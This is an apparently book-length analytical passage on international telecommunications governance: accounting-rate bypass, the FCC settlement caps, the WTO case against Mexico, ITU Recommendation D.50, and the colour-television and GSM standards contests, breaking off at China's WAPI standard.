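In an informal note for the WTO's council on trade in services, the ITU secretariat (2000) estimated that "perhaps as much as half" of international traffic passed outside the accounting-rate system. It gave no method, and the wording suggests the upper end of a guess. The note also reports that the number of circuits for public telephone calls had been falling since 1998 on the busiest routes, such as those between North America and Europe, while the number of private lines for internet traffic had grown greatly. This is consistent with a large shift, but those private lines may have carried mostly data that had never been telephone calls.

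A call outside the accounting-rate system did not necessarily break any rule. On many routes between countries with competitive markets, carriers had openly replaced accounting rates with charges for connecting to one another's networks. In December 1998 the ITU's members also revised Recommendation D.150 to let carriers in such countries settle on any commercial terms they liked, so some of the traffic outside the system complied with an ITU Recommendation. Call-back does not count as traffic outside the system, because it only reversed the direction of calls that stayed inside it.

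Still, if the estimate is anywhere near right, the traditional rules no longer covered a large share of the activity they were written for. But when carriers did use the accounting rate, they normally continued to divide it in half, so someone who looked only at the official route would have found excellent compliance.

### Was the lack of enforcement to blame?

The ITU had no more power to punish anyone in 1950 than in 1995, so the lack of enforcement alone can't explain why carriers abandoned the rules when they did.

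Some of the rules were binding. Under Article 6 of the 1988 treaty, carriers "shall" establish accounting rates by mutual agreement, and the appendix requires them to divide each rate into shares for the countries at either end. Only the rule that the shares be equal comes from a voluntary Recommendation, and that rule survived best. The treaty also permitted special arrangements, so a tribunal applying it faithfully would have had to approve simple resale between two consenting countries. Of the four ways round the rules, only refile without the destination's agreement clearly broke an international rule.

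The legal history is another reason to doubt that the form of the rules mattered much. Until 1973 the detailed provisions on telephone service were in binding regulations, which the United States had refused to sign. That year, as Drake and Cowhey both note, governments moved most of the provisions into non-binding Recommendations, and the United States signed the regulations that remained. If the loss of binding status had been decisive, carriers should have begun to leave the system soon afterwards. Some new competition appeared in the late 1970s, when transit carriers began to offer discounts for passing on other countries' calls, but American officials became seriously concerned about the imbalance only in the mid-1980s, and simple resale came in the 1990s.

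The large margin between price and cost better explains the motive. The American deficit in 1995 works out at 59 cents for each surplus minute, whereas the FCC estimated that completing a call from the United States cost 6 to 9 cents. The FCC wanted lower rates and its estimate may be too low, but even if the cost had been three times as high, carriers would have had plenty to gain by going round the accounting rate. Rates stayed well above cost even though Recommendation D.140 had called on carriers since 1992 to bring them closer to it. Malawi, Zambia, Zimbabwe, South Africa, Botswana and Mozambique sent each other roughly equal numbers of calls and let each carrier keep what it collected. The problem did not arise in the same form there because carriers had no payment to avoid.

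High prices had existed for decades, however, so new ways around the rules must partly explain the timing. Technology made private networks practical, and several governments ended their monopolies. These changes also weakened enforcement. When one company controlled every line into a country, it could refuse to deal with a carrier that ignored its terms. That refusal did much less harm to the carrier once calls could reach the country through a reseller, a third country or a data network.

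The attempts to stop call-back and refile also show that a binding rule achieves little when its enforcers cannot reach violators, as with call-back, or identify them, as with refile. Better enforcement might have slowed both practices, but it would have needed cooperation from the United States, whose policy was to promote itself as a hub for international traffic.

The departures only partly fit the prediction that the pairs of countries with most to gain from a side deal would leave first. By the ITU secretariat's count, countries that allowed competition were a minority of its 189 members but accounted for more than three-quarters of all traffic, so the departures did begin where traffic was heaviest. But the United States had its largest deficit with Mexico, at $876 million in 1995, and Mexico did not permit simple resale. Resale would have saved American carriers a great deal, mostly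 at the expense of Mexican carriers, but it needed Mexico's consent. Simple resale spread among countries whose governments already wanted cheaper calls, while refile and call-back reached countries that would have refused it.

### Cheaper calls and lost income

Callers mostly benefited from the bypasses. At the start of the 1990s, the *Financial Times* had accused the ITU of being a cartel that overcharged the public by tens of billions of dollars. Call-back gave people in countries where calls were expensive access to American prices, and simple resale brought some competition to routes where governments had not yet allowed new companies to build their own international networks. Carriers did not pass on all their savings. Stern and Kelly show that American settlement rates fell faster than the average price of a call, widening the gap between the two.

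Many poorer countries saw the same changes as a loss of income. The ITU secretariat estimated that net settlement payments from developed to developing countries came to about $40 billion between 1993 and 1998. In Jamaica and El Salvador, settlements provided about half of all telecommunications revenue. At a meeting of the ITU's study group on tariffs in May 1997, countries that relied on settlements asked for as much time as possible to find other sources of money. They argued that even the richest countries had used profits from some services to pay for expanding their networks.

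The $40 billion is what these countries received, not what they lost to bypass. Part of it covered the real cost of completing calls, and call-back increased settlements even as it reduced retail sales. The figure also doesn't show how much of the money carriers spent on new lines. The money ultimately came from callers, including migrants phoning home. Jamaica, for instance, had a large expatriate population in the United States and Canada. A Jamaican in New York who found a cheaper way to call her family saved money, but Jamaica's telephone company may have lost some revenue it could have used to connect another household.

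The ITU's members tried to cushion the losses. Their study group drafted guidelines to help developing countries move towards lower rates, but could not approve them in December 1999.

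## What changed when one regulator, and then a trade panel, enforced lower telephone rates?

In 1992 the ITU's study group on tariffs asked carriers, in Recommendation D.140, to bring their accounting rates down towards cost. In 1997 the FCC barred US carriers from paying more than fixed maximum rates, and in 2004 a WTO panel found that Mexico had broken a treaty commitment to keep such charges related to cost. All three actions addressed charges above cost, so comparing their results gives some idea of what enforcement added, though only a rough one, because many countries were opening their telephone markets to competition in the same years.

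### D.140 without enforcement

Under D.140, carriers should base their rates on cost, treat all foreign partners alike, review the rates periodically, and complete any transition within one to five years. The ITU would survey accounting rates and publish how they changed worldwide. The study group later added that carriers should reduce the accounting rate to no more than 1 SDR a minute by the end of 1998. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account and was then worth about $1.35, so the limit meant a settlement rate of about 68 cents a minute.

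This was not demanding, because the average accounting rate between the United States and other countries was already down to $1.03 in 1992, according to FCC figures reproduced in FindLaw's *FCC Proposes New International Settlement Rate Rules for Telecommunications Carriers*. Some individual routes must have been much more expensive, though.

The study group expected rates to fall quickly. According to the ITU, they fell worldwide by only 4% a year from 1992 to 1996, or about 15% in total. They then fell by 12% a year from 1996 to 1998, and by more than 20% a year after that. Costs were falling too. Pekka Tarjanne, the ITU's Secretary-General, said in 1997 that undersea cable and satellite capacity had become about 30% cheaper each year since 1988. Capacity is only part of the cost of a call, but the margin between rates and costs, which carriers had agreed to narrow, may well have widened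 in D.140's first four years.

The FCC received more than 120 comments on its own plan, including 90 from foreign carriers and governments, and most accepted that accounting rates needed reform. Yet the FCC's order, *International Settlement Rates* (1997), describes progress on D.140 as "slow, at best". One would expect this of a defection problem, because a carrier that cut its rates lost income at once and one that delayed faced no penalty.

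### The American cap on settlement rates

The FCC had also tried voluntary targets. It published benchmark rates for American carriers in 1992, the same year as D.140. In August 1997 it concluded that its efforts had not brought rates down to cost, and it made new benchmarks compulsory.

The maximum settlement rate was 15 cents a minute for countries with an annual income per head of at least $8,956, 19 cents for middle-income countries, and 23 cents for countries below $726. The order took effect on 1 January 1998. American carriers then had one year to negotiate compliant rates with rich countries, two years with upper-middle-income countries, three with lower-middle-income countries, four with poor countries, and five with countries that had fewer than one telephone line per hundred people.

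To calculate the limits, the FCC added up estimated prices for the three things a foreign carrier does to complete a call: carrying it over its half of the international link, switching it, and delivering it within the country. It used published tariffs because foreign carriers had not supplied data on their actual costs. The FCC acknowledged that the limits were still above cost, usually by a wide margin. A carrier that couldn't cover its costs under the limit could ask for an exception.

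The FCC had no authority over telephone companies abroad, so it limited what American carriers could pay them. Judge Tatel, writing for the US Court of Appeals in *Cable & Wireless P.L.C. v. FCC* (1999), explained what there was to regulate on the American side. Several American carriers competed for calls to a country that often had only one carrier, and that carrier could play them off against one another, a tactic known as whipsawing.

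Suppose two American carriers serve such a route. If both refuse to pay a high rate, the foreign monopoly eventually lowers it and each carrier earns $6 million a year. If only one refuses, it loses all its traffic to its rival and earns nothing, while the rival earns $8 million. If both pay, each earns $2 million. Each carrier earns more by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and earn $2 million, as in the tariff game between two countries. But the carriers, unlike the countries, answer to one regulator. A cap on payments prevents either carrier from paying the high rate, and each then earns $6 million.

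The foreign monopoly could still refuse American calls, but it had little reason to, because it would then earn nothing from them. If completing a call costs it 8 cents a minute, it makes a profit of 42 cents a minute at a settlement rate of 50 cents and 15 cents a minute at a rate of 23 cents.

When a foreign carrier would not agree to a lower rate, an American carrier could petition the FCC, and the foreign carrier had 35 days to reply. The FCC could ask the foreign government for help and, ultimately, make sure no American carrier paid more than the benchmark. It also used access to the American market as leverage. A foreign carrier whose American affiliate wanted to carry calls to its home country had to offer American carriers the benchmark rate immediately. The FCC allowed simple resale on a route only if at least half of the route's traffic was settled at or below the benchmark.

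The FCC offered to waive enforcement if governments agreed on a substantially equivalent multilateral measure in good time. It presented the benchmarks as a way to carry out D.140, whose framework it had used to decide which costs to count. US law thus gave the non-binding standard some force, though only on routes to and from the United States.

### The court ruling and its critics

Parties representing more than 100 foreign governments, regulators and telephone companies challenged the order in the American courts. They argued that the FCC was regulating foreign carriers, and that the 1988 telecommunication regulations, a treaty, left accounting rates to mutual agreement between carriers. In January 1999 the court upheld the whole order. It recognised that the order would in practice cut foreign carriers' charges, but held that a rule for domestic companies may have consequences abroad.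 Another article of the treaty allows each state to require that carriers obtain its authorisation, and the court agreed with the FCC that this power lets a state attach reasonable conditions.

Spiwak (1999), in *From International Competitive Carrier to the WTO*, accused the court of approving the FCC's role as "cartel manager". He pointed out that American carriers brought so much traffic that they had great bargaining power when they acted together. He wrote that Japan and France also had large deficits with some of their partners, so the United States was not the only victim. He also doubted that the order would be enforced, since an American carrier would hardly ask the FCC to declare its own rates unlawful.

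Spiwak is right that the order made competing buyers act as one, and the court said much the same when it approved the order. Whether this was fair is a separate question from whether it could work. His objection to the enforcement procedure is weaker if an American carrier believes its rivals face the same limit, because the carrier can then lower its costs by complaining, without losing business.

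He also warned of a trade war and interrupted traffic, and the warning had some basis. In 2004 the FCC adopted safeguards against foreign carriers that tried to force rates up by cutting circuits or threatening to. It said such tactics had already disrupted negotiations.

### The ITU's own targets

The order prompted the ITU to be more specific. In March 1998 it held a policy forum on trade in telecommunications, which led to a focus group that was asked to propose target rates and finished in November. According to the ITU's *Transitional Arrangements Towards Cost-Oriented*, the WTO's agreement on basic telecommunications and the FCC's order brought the issue "to a head". Another ITU page describes the new targets as a counterbalance to the FCC's unilateral approach.

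| | FCC benchmarks | ITU focus group's targets |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | American carriers may not pay more | Non-binding |
| How countries are grouped | By income, with extra time for those with the fewest telephones | By telephone lines per 100 people, with separate groups for small islands and the least developed countries |
| Countries analysed | 72 | 224 countries and territories |
| Lowest rate | 15 cents | 5.8 cents, for countries with more than 50 lines per 100 people |
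| Highest rate | 23 cents | 44.3 cents, for countries with less than one line per 100 people |
| Deadlines | One to five years from January 1998 | End of 2001, or up to 2004 for the least developed countries |

The ITU's targets were stricter than the FCC's for developed countries, which generated most of the traffic, and more lenient for the majority of countries. A poor country that depended on settlements therefore had good reason to prefer the ITU's targets. The United States would have gained on its routes to rich countries, but competition was already lowering many of those rates, and the ITU's limit of 44 cents for the poorest countries was nearly twice the FCC's.

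The study group accepted the targets with minor changes in June 1999 and expected to add them to D.140 by the end of the year. That December, it failed to approve the guidelines on the transition and referred the matter to the ITU assembly to be held in Montreal in autumn 2000. It agreed, however, that any such guidelines should discourage countries from acting unilaterally. By December 1999, the first American deadline had passed and the second was weeks away.

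### Did the order bring rates down?

The FCC marked the first anniversary of its order with figures for the average accounting rate on American routes.

| Year | Average accounting rate | Fall in cents | Fall in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $1.03 | | |
| 1993 | $0.96 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 1994 | $0.91 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 1995 | $0.82 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 1996 | $0.73 | 9 | 11.0 |
| 1997 | $0.64 | 9 | 12.3 |
| 1998 | $0.55 | 9 | 14.1 |

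The average rate fell by exactly 9 cents in each of the four years from 1995, so the order made no visible difference to the trend. The percentage fall grew each year only because the same 9 cents came off a smaller rate. The rate was already falling by 11% in 1996, a year before the FCC acted.

These figures can't settle whether the order affected the decline, because they end in August 1998, before the first deadline in January 1999. Carriers may also have begun making concessions in anticipation of the order, since the FCC published its proposal in December 1996. The decline might have slowed without the order, though the series shows no sign of this.

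Competition is the main rival explanation. In the WTO agreement of February 1997, 69 countries with 95% of the world market agreed to admit foreign competitors, and the FCC timed its order to take effect on the same day as the agreement. The worldwide decline of more than 20% a year after 1998 coincided with the American deadlines, the opening of markets and the growth of bypass. The FCC expected competition to push many rates below its benchmarks, making the benchmarks irrelevant in those cases.

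By August 1998, 21 countries had rates at or below their benchmarks. All but Jamaica were rich, and several had reached those rates without the order. When the FCC issued it, American carriers already paid Sweden 8 cents a minute and the United Kingdom no more than 10.5 cents. The order is more likely to have mattered where a monopoly remained, since no competitor could undercut the incumbent. One test would be to compare the rates those countries charged American carriers, which the FCC capped, with the rates they charged European carriers, which it did not. If only the American rates fell as each deadline arrived, the order would account for most of the decline.

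The FCC's staff estimated that the fall in settlement rates saved American consumers up to $38 billion between 1997 and 2002. The estimate comes from a regulator that had itself worked to lower those rates. The FCC's *International Settlements Policy and U.S.-International Accounting Rates*, which reports the figure, describes the benchmarks only as contributing to the fall, so the order's own share of the savings must be smaller.

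The estimate also depends on carriers having passed the savings on to callers. Before the order, Hong Kong's and Japan's international carriers told the FCC that American prices for calls to their countries had risen while their accounting rates fell, and the FCC conceded that competition in parts of its own market was insufficient. The estimated savings average about $6.3 billion a year, more than the entire American settlement deficit of $5.4 billion in 1996, so the total probably depends heavily on how the staff valued the growth in calls. Even after these reductions, the FCC concluded in 2004 that rates on most routes were still above cost.

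### The WTO case against Mexico

The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) allows each member to choose which sectors to open. In telecommunications, 69 members also accepted all or part of a Reference Paper, whose regulatory principles bind the members that adopt them. One principle requires a dominant carrier to connect other companies' calls at "cost-oriented" rates. D.140 had recommended such rates since 1992, but a member that broke its Reference Paper commitment could be taken before a WTO panel.

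Mexico had accepted the commitment and opened long-distance service to competition, and 27 carriers operated there. *Mexico*, Neven and Mavroidis's commentary on the case, describes the rules that kept these carriers from competing for incoming international calls. Telmex, the former monopoly, negotiated one settlement rate for all carriers because it had the most outgoing calls. Each carrier that operated an international gateway then received a share of incoming calls equal to its share of outgoing calls.

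Suppose a small Mexican carrier handled 5% of outgoing calls and wanted more of the calls from the United States. It couldn't offer American companies a lower rate, because all Mexican carriers had to charge the same rate. Even if it secretly did, it would have to hand over every call above its 5% quota to the other carriers. Telmex could therefore set the price much as a monopoly would.

The United States complained in August 2000 that Mexico had not made Telmex connect American calls on reasonable terms or stopped it from acting anti-competitively. CUTS International's *The Mexico Telecoms Case* (2023) notes that the United States also objected that Mexico prevented American suppliers from providing simple resale. Neven and Mavroidis cite an account that traces the dispute to rivalry among American companies. In that account, Sprint had made an agreement with Telmex, while AT&T and MCI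 had to settle for smaller partners and asked their government for help.

In April 2004, the panel found that Mexico had not ensured cost-oriented rates, had not maintained adequate measures to prevent anti-competitive practices, and had not given American suppliers reasonable access to its networks, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services*. The panel rejected the claims about companies that had no network of their own in Mexico, because Mexico had made no commitment to admit them. *Telecommunications and the World Trade Organization* (Wellenius, Galarza and Guermazi, 2005) reports that the panel also treated the uniform rate and the sharing of traffic as anti-competitive, even though Mexican law required them.

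Mexico defended its rates by comparing them with the ITU's and the FCC's benchmarks. The USTR replied in a written submission that neither set was presented as cost-oriented. This was true of the FCC's benchmarks, which the FCC had described as above cost when it adopted them. The panel chose a stricter measure, long-run average incremental cost, which is the additional cost per minute of providing a service, including the equipment it needs. The ITU's voluntary targets did not save Mexico from its binding commitment, although a voluntary standard had helped the complainant defeat a binding regulation in the sardines dispute.

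Neither government appealed, and on 1 June 2004, the day the WTO adopted the report, they announced a settlement. The ITU's *World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement Body Adopts Panel Report on Mexican Measures* reproduces the terms. Mexico had two months to abolish the uniform rate, the traffic quotas and Telmex's role as negotiator for all carriers, and thirteen months to allow companies to resell international calls through Mexican carriers' networks. The United States accepted that Mexico would continue to prohibit simple resale. Instead of fixing a rate, the governments relied on competition to produce reasonable ones, on condition that rates did not rise above those carriers had negotiated in May. Mexico published its resale rules in August 2005, five years after the complaint.

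The case therefore changed Mexican law without trade sanctions. Its effect on prices is less certain, because carriers negotiated new rates while the case was still under way.

The United States had applied rules similar to Mexico's to its own carriers. Since the 1980s the FCC had required all of them to accept the same rate on a route and to share incoming calls in proportion to their outgoing ones. The resemblance was awkward, even though the FCC was protecting competing buyers from foreign monopolies, while the Mexican rules strengthened a dominant seller. On 30 March 2004, three days before the WTO circulated the panel's report, the FCC lifted these requirements on routes that met its benchmarks.

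### Did the panel stretch the rules?

Neven and Mavroidis think the panel misidentified the transaction. When someone in Texas calls Mexico, the customer and the American carrier are both in the United States. Telmex sells the American carrier a service across the border, so Mexico is the exporter. The panel treated the American carrier as the exporter, and Mexico had made no commitment about the prices of its own exports. Neven and Mavroidis also argue that the Reference Paper applies only to foreign companies established in the country, that it does not cover cartels, and that a trade panel without expertise in telecommunications should not have imposed one contested measure of cost.

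Sidak complained in *Uberregulation Without Economics* that the WTO had made itself a specialised global regulator of domestic telecommunications policy. *Clarifying the meaning of WTO telecommunications obligations* answers the critics and offers the ruling as guidance for other regulators.

The objection about who exports what is serious because it concerns whether Mexico had made the promise at all. The panel needed some way to measure cost, since the text requires "cost-oriented" rates, but it could have chosen a less strict one. No higher WTO body reviewed its reading because there was no appeal. A state that accepts a dispute body risks having vague wording interpreted more strictly than it intended, which is one reason for governments to keep technical standards voluntary.

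### A standard with nothing to enforce

Recommendation D.50, on internet connections between countries, had no legal force either, but such force probably would not have helped. When two internet providers exchanged roughly equal traffic, they often charged each other nothing. Otherwise, the provider that asked for the connection usually paid for the whole circuit. Providers in developing countries, whose customers mostly wanted material stored in North America or Europe, thought this unfair, since in telephony each side had paid for half.

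The ITU adopted D.50 as a compromise at its assembly in October 2000. Under D.50, providers should negotiate a commercial agreement that both accept and take into account the "possible need for compensation" for such things as traffic flow and the cost of transmission. The ITU's *International Internet Connectivity* confirms that D.50 prescribes no formula. A provider in Kenya would comply whether it agreed to pay for the entire circuit to New York or only half, so a court with power to enforce D.50 would have had almost nothing to order.

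The United States and Greece still declared that they would not apply it. In its statement, *U.S. Delegation Opposes Plan to Set Charges on Internet* (2000), the American delegation called the text premature and contradictory, and objected to the ITU suggesting any conditions for commercial agreements. Fiona Alexander, then a new member of the delegation, recalls in CEPA's *The Millennium Mess Over Internet Charging* that the United States never did apply it and that the quarrel continued for the rest of her government career. Formally rejecting a text that one is free to ignore seems odd, but perhaps the delegation worried about what might follow, since other countries had wanted a cost-sharing system like the one for telephone calls.

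The ITU revised D.50 in 2008 and 2011 and published supplements to it until 2013, but that doesn't mean it changed what anyone paid. In the early 2000s, the ITU's own experts had suggested the more practical step of exchanging local traffic within each region, so that providers would need less capacity to other continents.

### A treaty with two versions

The 2012 revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations had the legal force that Recommendation D.50 lacked, but many states refused to sign it. As a result, some states were under the 2012 version and others under the 1988 version. A government has more reason to refuse a treaty it dislikes than to leave the system over a Recommendation, because it would have to obey the treaty but can ignore the Recommendation.

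The 2012 text is also weaker in places. Hill (2024) compares the two versions in *Items for the Final Report Annex*, a contribution to an ITU review of the regulations. The 1988 requirement that states "shall ensure" that carriers cooperate in running the international network became "shall endeavour to ensure" in 2012. Several new articles are equally mild. States are to "endeavour" to see that telephone numbers are used only by those assigned them, and they "should" create good conditions for regional exchanges of traffic, much as the experts on D.50 had suggested.

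Hill nevertheless wants treaty rules for international telecommunication and proposes new ones, including one that would require states to ensure that AI systems do not have full autonomous control of critical parts of the international network.

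## Why did colour television split into rival standards when European mobile telephony did not?

The telephone carriers had common rules and found ways round them, whereas European broadcasters never agreed on a common rule for colour television. From 1955 to 1966, delegates to the ITU's International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR) tried and failed to settle on a single European system. Yet in 1987 European telephone operators agreed to build a single digital mobile system, GSM, and then built it. Neither project had a tribunal to enforce compliance.

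### How the three colour systems differ

A colour broadcast carries a brightness signal, which black-and-white sets can also use, and two signals that describe the colours. The American system, NTSC, is named after the National Television System Committee, which chose it in 1953. NTSC combines the two colour signals in one wave and sends them with every line of the picture. The receiver gets the hue from the wave's phase, meaning the position of its peaks relative to a reference. If a cable or relay station shifts the phase, the hue changes and faces may turn green.

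PAL and SECAM modify NTSC in different ways to deal with this fault, according to the technology website Tekkiepix. PAL, which Walter Bruch developed at the West German company Telefunken, reverses the phase from one line to the next. An error that makes a face too red on one line makes it too green on the next, and the two cancel out. SECAM, by the French inventor Henri de France, sends only one colour signal with each line and alternates between the two signals. A memory device in the set stores each signal until the other arrives.

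The American company RCA and its competitors argued fiercely over the merits of these designs, but according to *Time* magazine's *Europe: The Coming of Color*, the competitors also pointed out that only 5% of the parts differed.

### From Stockholm to Oslo

Europe was already divided over black-and-white television. When the CCIR met in Stockholm in 1948, Britain wanted 405-line pictures, France wanted 819 and the Dutch company Philips supported 625. Two years later the CCIR's television study group gave up on unanimity, because several countries had begun regular broadcasts and viewers owned many sets. *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets’ market in France (1948-1985)* (Gaillard, 2007) reports that Belgium alone ended up with four standards.

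Colour offered a second chance at a common television standard. In 1955 most CCIR members expected to adopt NTSC, but Henri de France patented SECAM the following year, and Bruch presented PAL in late 1962. A group under the European Broadcasting Union then produced almost 200 research reports on the three systems. The CCIR's study group was to choose between them at a meeting in Vienna that opened on 24 March 1965.

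Two days before the conference opened, France and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Paris under which the Soviet Union would adopt SECAM and the two countries would develop it further together. France told the West German government only on 19 March, although their 1963 friendship treaty provided for consultation, as Pfeil describes in *Der Platz der wissenschaftlich-technologischen Beziehungen im Prozeß der Europäischen Integration*.

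In Vienna, the Germans and Americans responded to the pact by presenting their systems under a joint label, QAM. Gaillard calls QAM a common standard, but the American magazine Radio-Electronics (1966) described it as a term that fitted both systems and expressed a hope of compromise. When the delegations stated their preferences on 6 April, 22 favoured SECAM, 12 favoured PAL, 6 favoured NTSC and 3 gave no opinion.

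SECAM's 22 supporters were a bare majority of the 43 delegations. If the CCIR had been able to bind its members by majority vote, West Germany and Britain would have had to adopt a system whose support came mostly from Eastern Europe. They would probably have refused, so a power to enforce decisions might only have postponed the dispute.

The last attempt at a common standard came at the CCIR's assembly in Oslo in June and July 1966. *What Happened at Oslo?* (Haskett, 1967) draws on interviews with two American delegates, George Brown of RCA and Frederick Remley of a society of television engineers. Brown recalled that the chairman of the study group asked for "expressions of opinions" instead of votes, then asked whether delegates had authority to change their position. The Germans said they would have to consult five or ten agencies at home, which would take nearly a year, and the British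 gave much the same answer.

France and the Soviet Union had brought a new design, SECAM IV, that was technically closer to PAL and NTSC. According to Brown, France proposed that everyone stop work on other systems and spend a year perfecting SECAM IV. If it failed, they would all adopt the existing French system, SECAM III. A country that preferred PAL would therefore have given it up whether or not SECAM IV worked. By Gaillard's count, 15 delegations supported an improved SECAM III, 12 supported PAL and only 3 supported SECAM IV.

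The official record, the CCIR's *Documents of the XIth Plenary Assembly* (1967), lists the choice of a European colour system among its reports, and none of the Recommendations on television selects a system. The CCIR never issued an international colour standard, so no country broke one.

### What each government wanted

French manufacturers had good reason to fear a shared standard. In February 1965 Philippe Olivier, an adviser to the information minister, Alain Peyrefitte, warned that West German factories made television sets for 25 to 30% less than French ones. An incompatible colour system could protect French companies within the Common Market, where quotas and customs duties no longer did. A former head of French broadcasting had already described the 819-line standard as a "technical bolt" more effective than a tariff. President de Gaulle also wanted an electronics industry independent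 of the United States and treated SECAM as a matter of national prestige.

These aims conflicted. France was urging its neighbours to adopt SECAM, but if West Germany had agreed, its factories could have made SECAM sets for French customers at lower cost than French factories could. French officials may have thought that licence fees and prestige would make up for the extra competition.

West Germany was Europe's largest exporter of television sets and stood to gain if its neighbours used the same system. German manufacturers at first preferred NTSC, which was already well tested. Bruch won them over to PAL partly by promising a licence fee of only 0.3% of the invoice price. The foreign ministry in Bonn also valued PAL's similarity to the American system, which made the large American market easier to reach.

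Patents gave both sides less reason to compromise. PAL used many SECAM patents, so German companies paid the French owners even when they sold PAL sets. Gaillard cites an estimate that France earned 500 million francs from SECAM patents after spending 100 million on research. Andreas Fickers's *"Politique de la grandeur" versus "Made in Germany"* (2014) concludes that both Telefunken and the company that held the SECAM patents had an interest in preventing a single European standard, because each could collect fees if there were two.

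The Soviet Union obtained French scientific and financial cooperation, and *Time* suggested that recent French trade concessions might also sway it. East Germany hoped that negotiating over SECAM would bring it closer to diplomatic recognition. It gained little, for France never let its chief negotiator into Paris in about four years of talks, according to Glaubitz (2003), in *PAL oder SECAM?*

Britain seems to have chosen PAL more for engineering reasons. Hood (1966), in *The Colour War*, wrote that British engineers had first leaned towards NTSC, but long tests convinced them that PAL gave better pictures where reception was poor. Gaillard adds de Gaulle's veto of Britain's entry into the Common Market as a political reason for refusing SECAM.

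France kept offering inducements after Oslo. According to West German diplomatic records that Pfeil cites, a Norwegian official said France would consent to a NATO-related contract for Norway only if Norway adopted SECAM. An Italian official said France had offered the head of Fiat a larger stake in Citroën if he would support the system. Both accounts come from the records of France's rival, so they are weak evidence about the offers themselves, but they show how West German diplomats understood the contest.

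### Did the Franco-Soviet pact cause the split?

France and West Germany disagreed well before the pact. West German industry and the postal ministry had chosen PAL in 1964, and talks between the two governments that July produced no agreement. France had already kept its own 819-line standard with support from only Belgium and Luxembourg, so it would probably have kept SECAM without Soviet help.

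Some evidence supports the opposite view. On 19 January 1965 a West German state secretary proposed to Peyrefitte that France and West Germany try again to make their systems compatible, and Chancellor Erhard raised the subject with de Gaulle the next day. The pact made such an agreement harder, because France could no longer change SECAM without considering its new partner. But Pfeil also dates the final hardening of positions to those same weeks, before anyone had signed the pact.

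The pact had a larger effect in Eastern Europe. From March 1965, engineers at the East German post office's television laboratory strongly preferred PAL, based on their own tests. The government nevertheless followed the Soviet Union and chose SECAM in a secret decision in December 1966. Without the pact, East Germany might well have used the same system as West Germany.

French officials hoped the pact would end the division on their terms. In a note of September 1965, Olivier predicted that the Soviet Union would bring in the socialist countries, East Germany's choice would then bring in West Germany, and support for PAL would collapse. The socialist countries followed, but West Germany did not. The pact gave the French system a much larger territory, but it did not create the disagreement between Paris and Bonn.

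### What the split cost

Broadcasters needed converters to exchange colour programmes, and Remley complained that a major live event required a separate camera crew for each system. The CCIR's members had limited the damage by agreeing, some years before Oslo, that all European colour broadcasts would have 625 lines. An East German with a SECAM set could still watch West German programmes, but only in black and white.

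The cost to viewers is harder to isolate. In 1967 the average French-made set cost 80% more in French shops than a German-made one in West German shops. The colour split can't have caused this gap, because France was only then introducing colour. Some of it probably came from the 819-line standard, which a French engineer had estimated in 1949 would add 25 to 30% to the price of a set. A 1973 French study found that French-made colour sets would have been competitive under equal technical and tax conditions, but that having to receive 819-line broadcasts as well added about 10% to their cost.

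French manufacturers sold few sets abroad but kept their home market. Imports supplied only 6% of the colour sets bought in France in 1970 and 19% in 1976. The barrier to imports weakened as components became cheaper, and in 1975 Philips's French subsidiary began making sets that could receive both PAL and SECAM.

### How European operators secured GSM

In 1982 the association of European postal and telephone administrations set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to design a mobile telephone system for the whole continent. France and West Germany agreed in 1984 to develop it jointly, according to *Our history*, a timeline by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. *Operators cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (Dupuis, 2007) lists a cooperation that also included Britain and Italy.

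The committee settled the basic design in 1987. That year the four countries agreed in Bonn that Europe should have a single standard and that their operators should offer a commercial service by 1991. The Science Museum in London holds the British copy of the agreement, which it describes in *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*.

The operators signed their own memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. GSMA's *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007) and Hillebrand (2007), in *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, count 15 operators from 13 countries. Temple (2007), in *GSM MoU The Commercial Strategy*, gives 14 operators, and the 1996 chronology *GSM Milestones* (Tech Insider) gives 13 members from 12 areas. Fifteen has the best support, since GSMA grew out of the memorandum.

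According to *all agreed*, a history by the Swedish equipment manufacturer Ericsson, the operators committed to building their next networks to a common standard and opening them in 1991. They also agreed to coordinate purchasing timetables, numbering and tariff principles.

The shared date reduced the risk for manufacturers. Suppose a company must spend $100 million to design GSM equipment and earns $10 million, after production costs, from each operator that buys it. It loses $50 million if five operators buy and makes $50 million if 15 do. It will start work only if it expects most of the operators to buy at about the same time, and no operator can place an order until a manufacturer starts work. The memorandum gave both sides a reason to go ahead.

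Operators signed ten contracts for network equipment in autumn 1988, before engineers froze the first full specification in 1990. After signing, an operator that changed its mind risked breaking a contract as well as a voluntary promise. The operators still missed their launch date. Systems were running at an exhibition in 1991, according to Tech Insider's chronology, but the first commercial service, by Radiolinja in Finland, started in January 1992. Thirteen networks were on air by the end of that year. The delay did little harm to the standard because the operators had already bought compatible equipment.

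A 1987 European Community directive required member states to make part of the 900 MHz band available for GSM. Temple gives the amount as 10 MHz in each direction. He also writes that governments adopted a policy of licensing two competing operators, explicitly to support GSM.

| Part of the arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
| Technical specification | Voluntary standard |
| Operators' memorandum of 1987 | Voluntary undertaking, with a launch date |
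| Equipment contracts of 1988 | Enforceable between each operator and its supplier |
| Frequency directive of 1987 | Law binding the Community's member states |
| Operating licences | National law |

The directive could clear other users out of the radio spectrum, which the memorandum could not do, but the commitment to buy networks came from the memorandum. The law can't be the whole explanation. The Community had only 12 members in 1987, so the directive did not bind all 13 countries in the memorandum. Nor did it bind Finland, where the first commercial service opened.

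### A bilateral deal that protected a common standard

Deals between two countries do not always divide a market. The Franco-German agreement of 1984 supported a common standard, and a 2004 deal between the United States and China kept a national standard from dividing the market for wireless network equipment.

In 2003 China adopted its own security standard for wireless networks, WAPI, and planned to make it compulsory from June 2004. Equipment elsewhere followed the international Wi-Fi standards. China had a reasonable complaint about those standards, because attackers could easily break the original Wi-Fi encryption. But foreign manufacturers would have had to get WAPI's encryption method through a small group of Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors.

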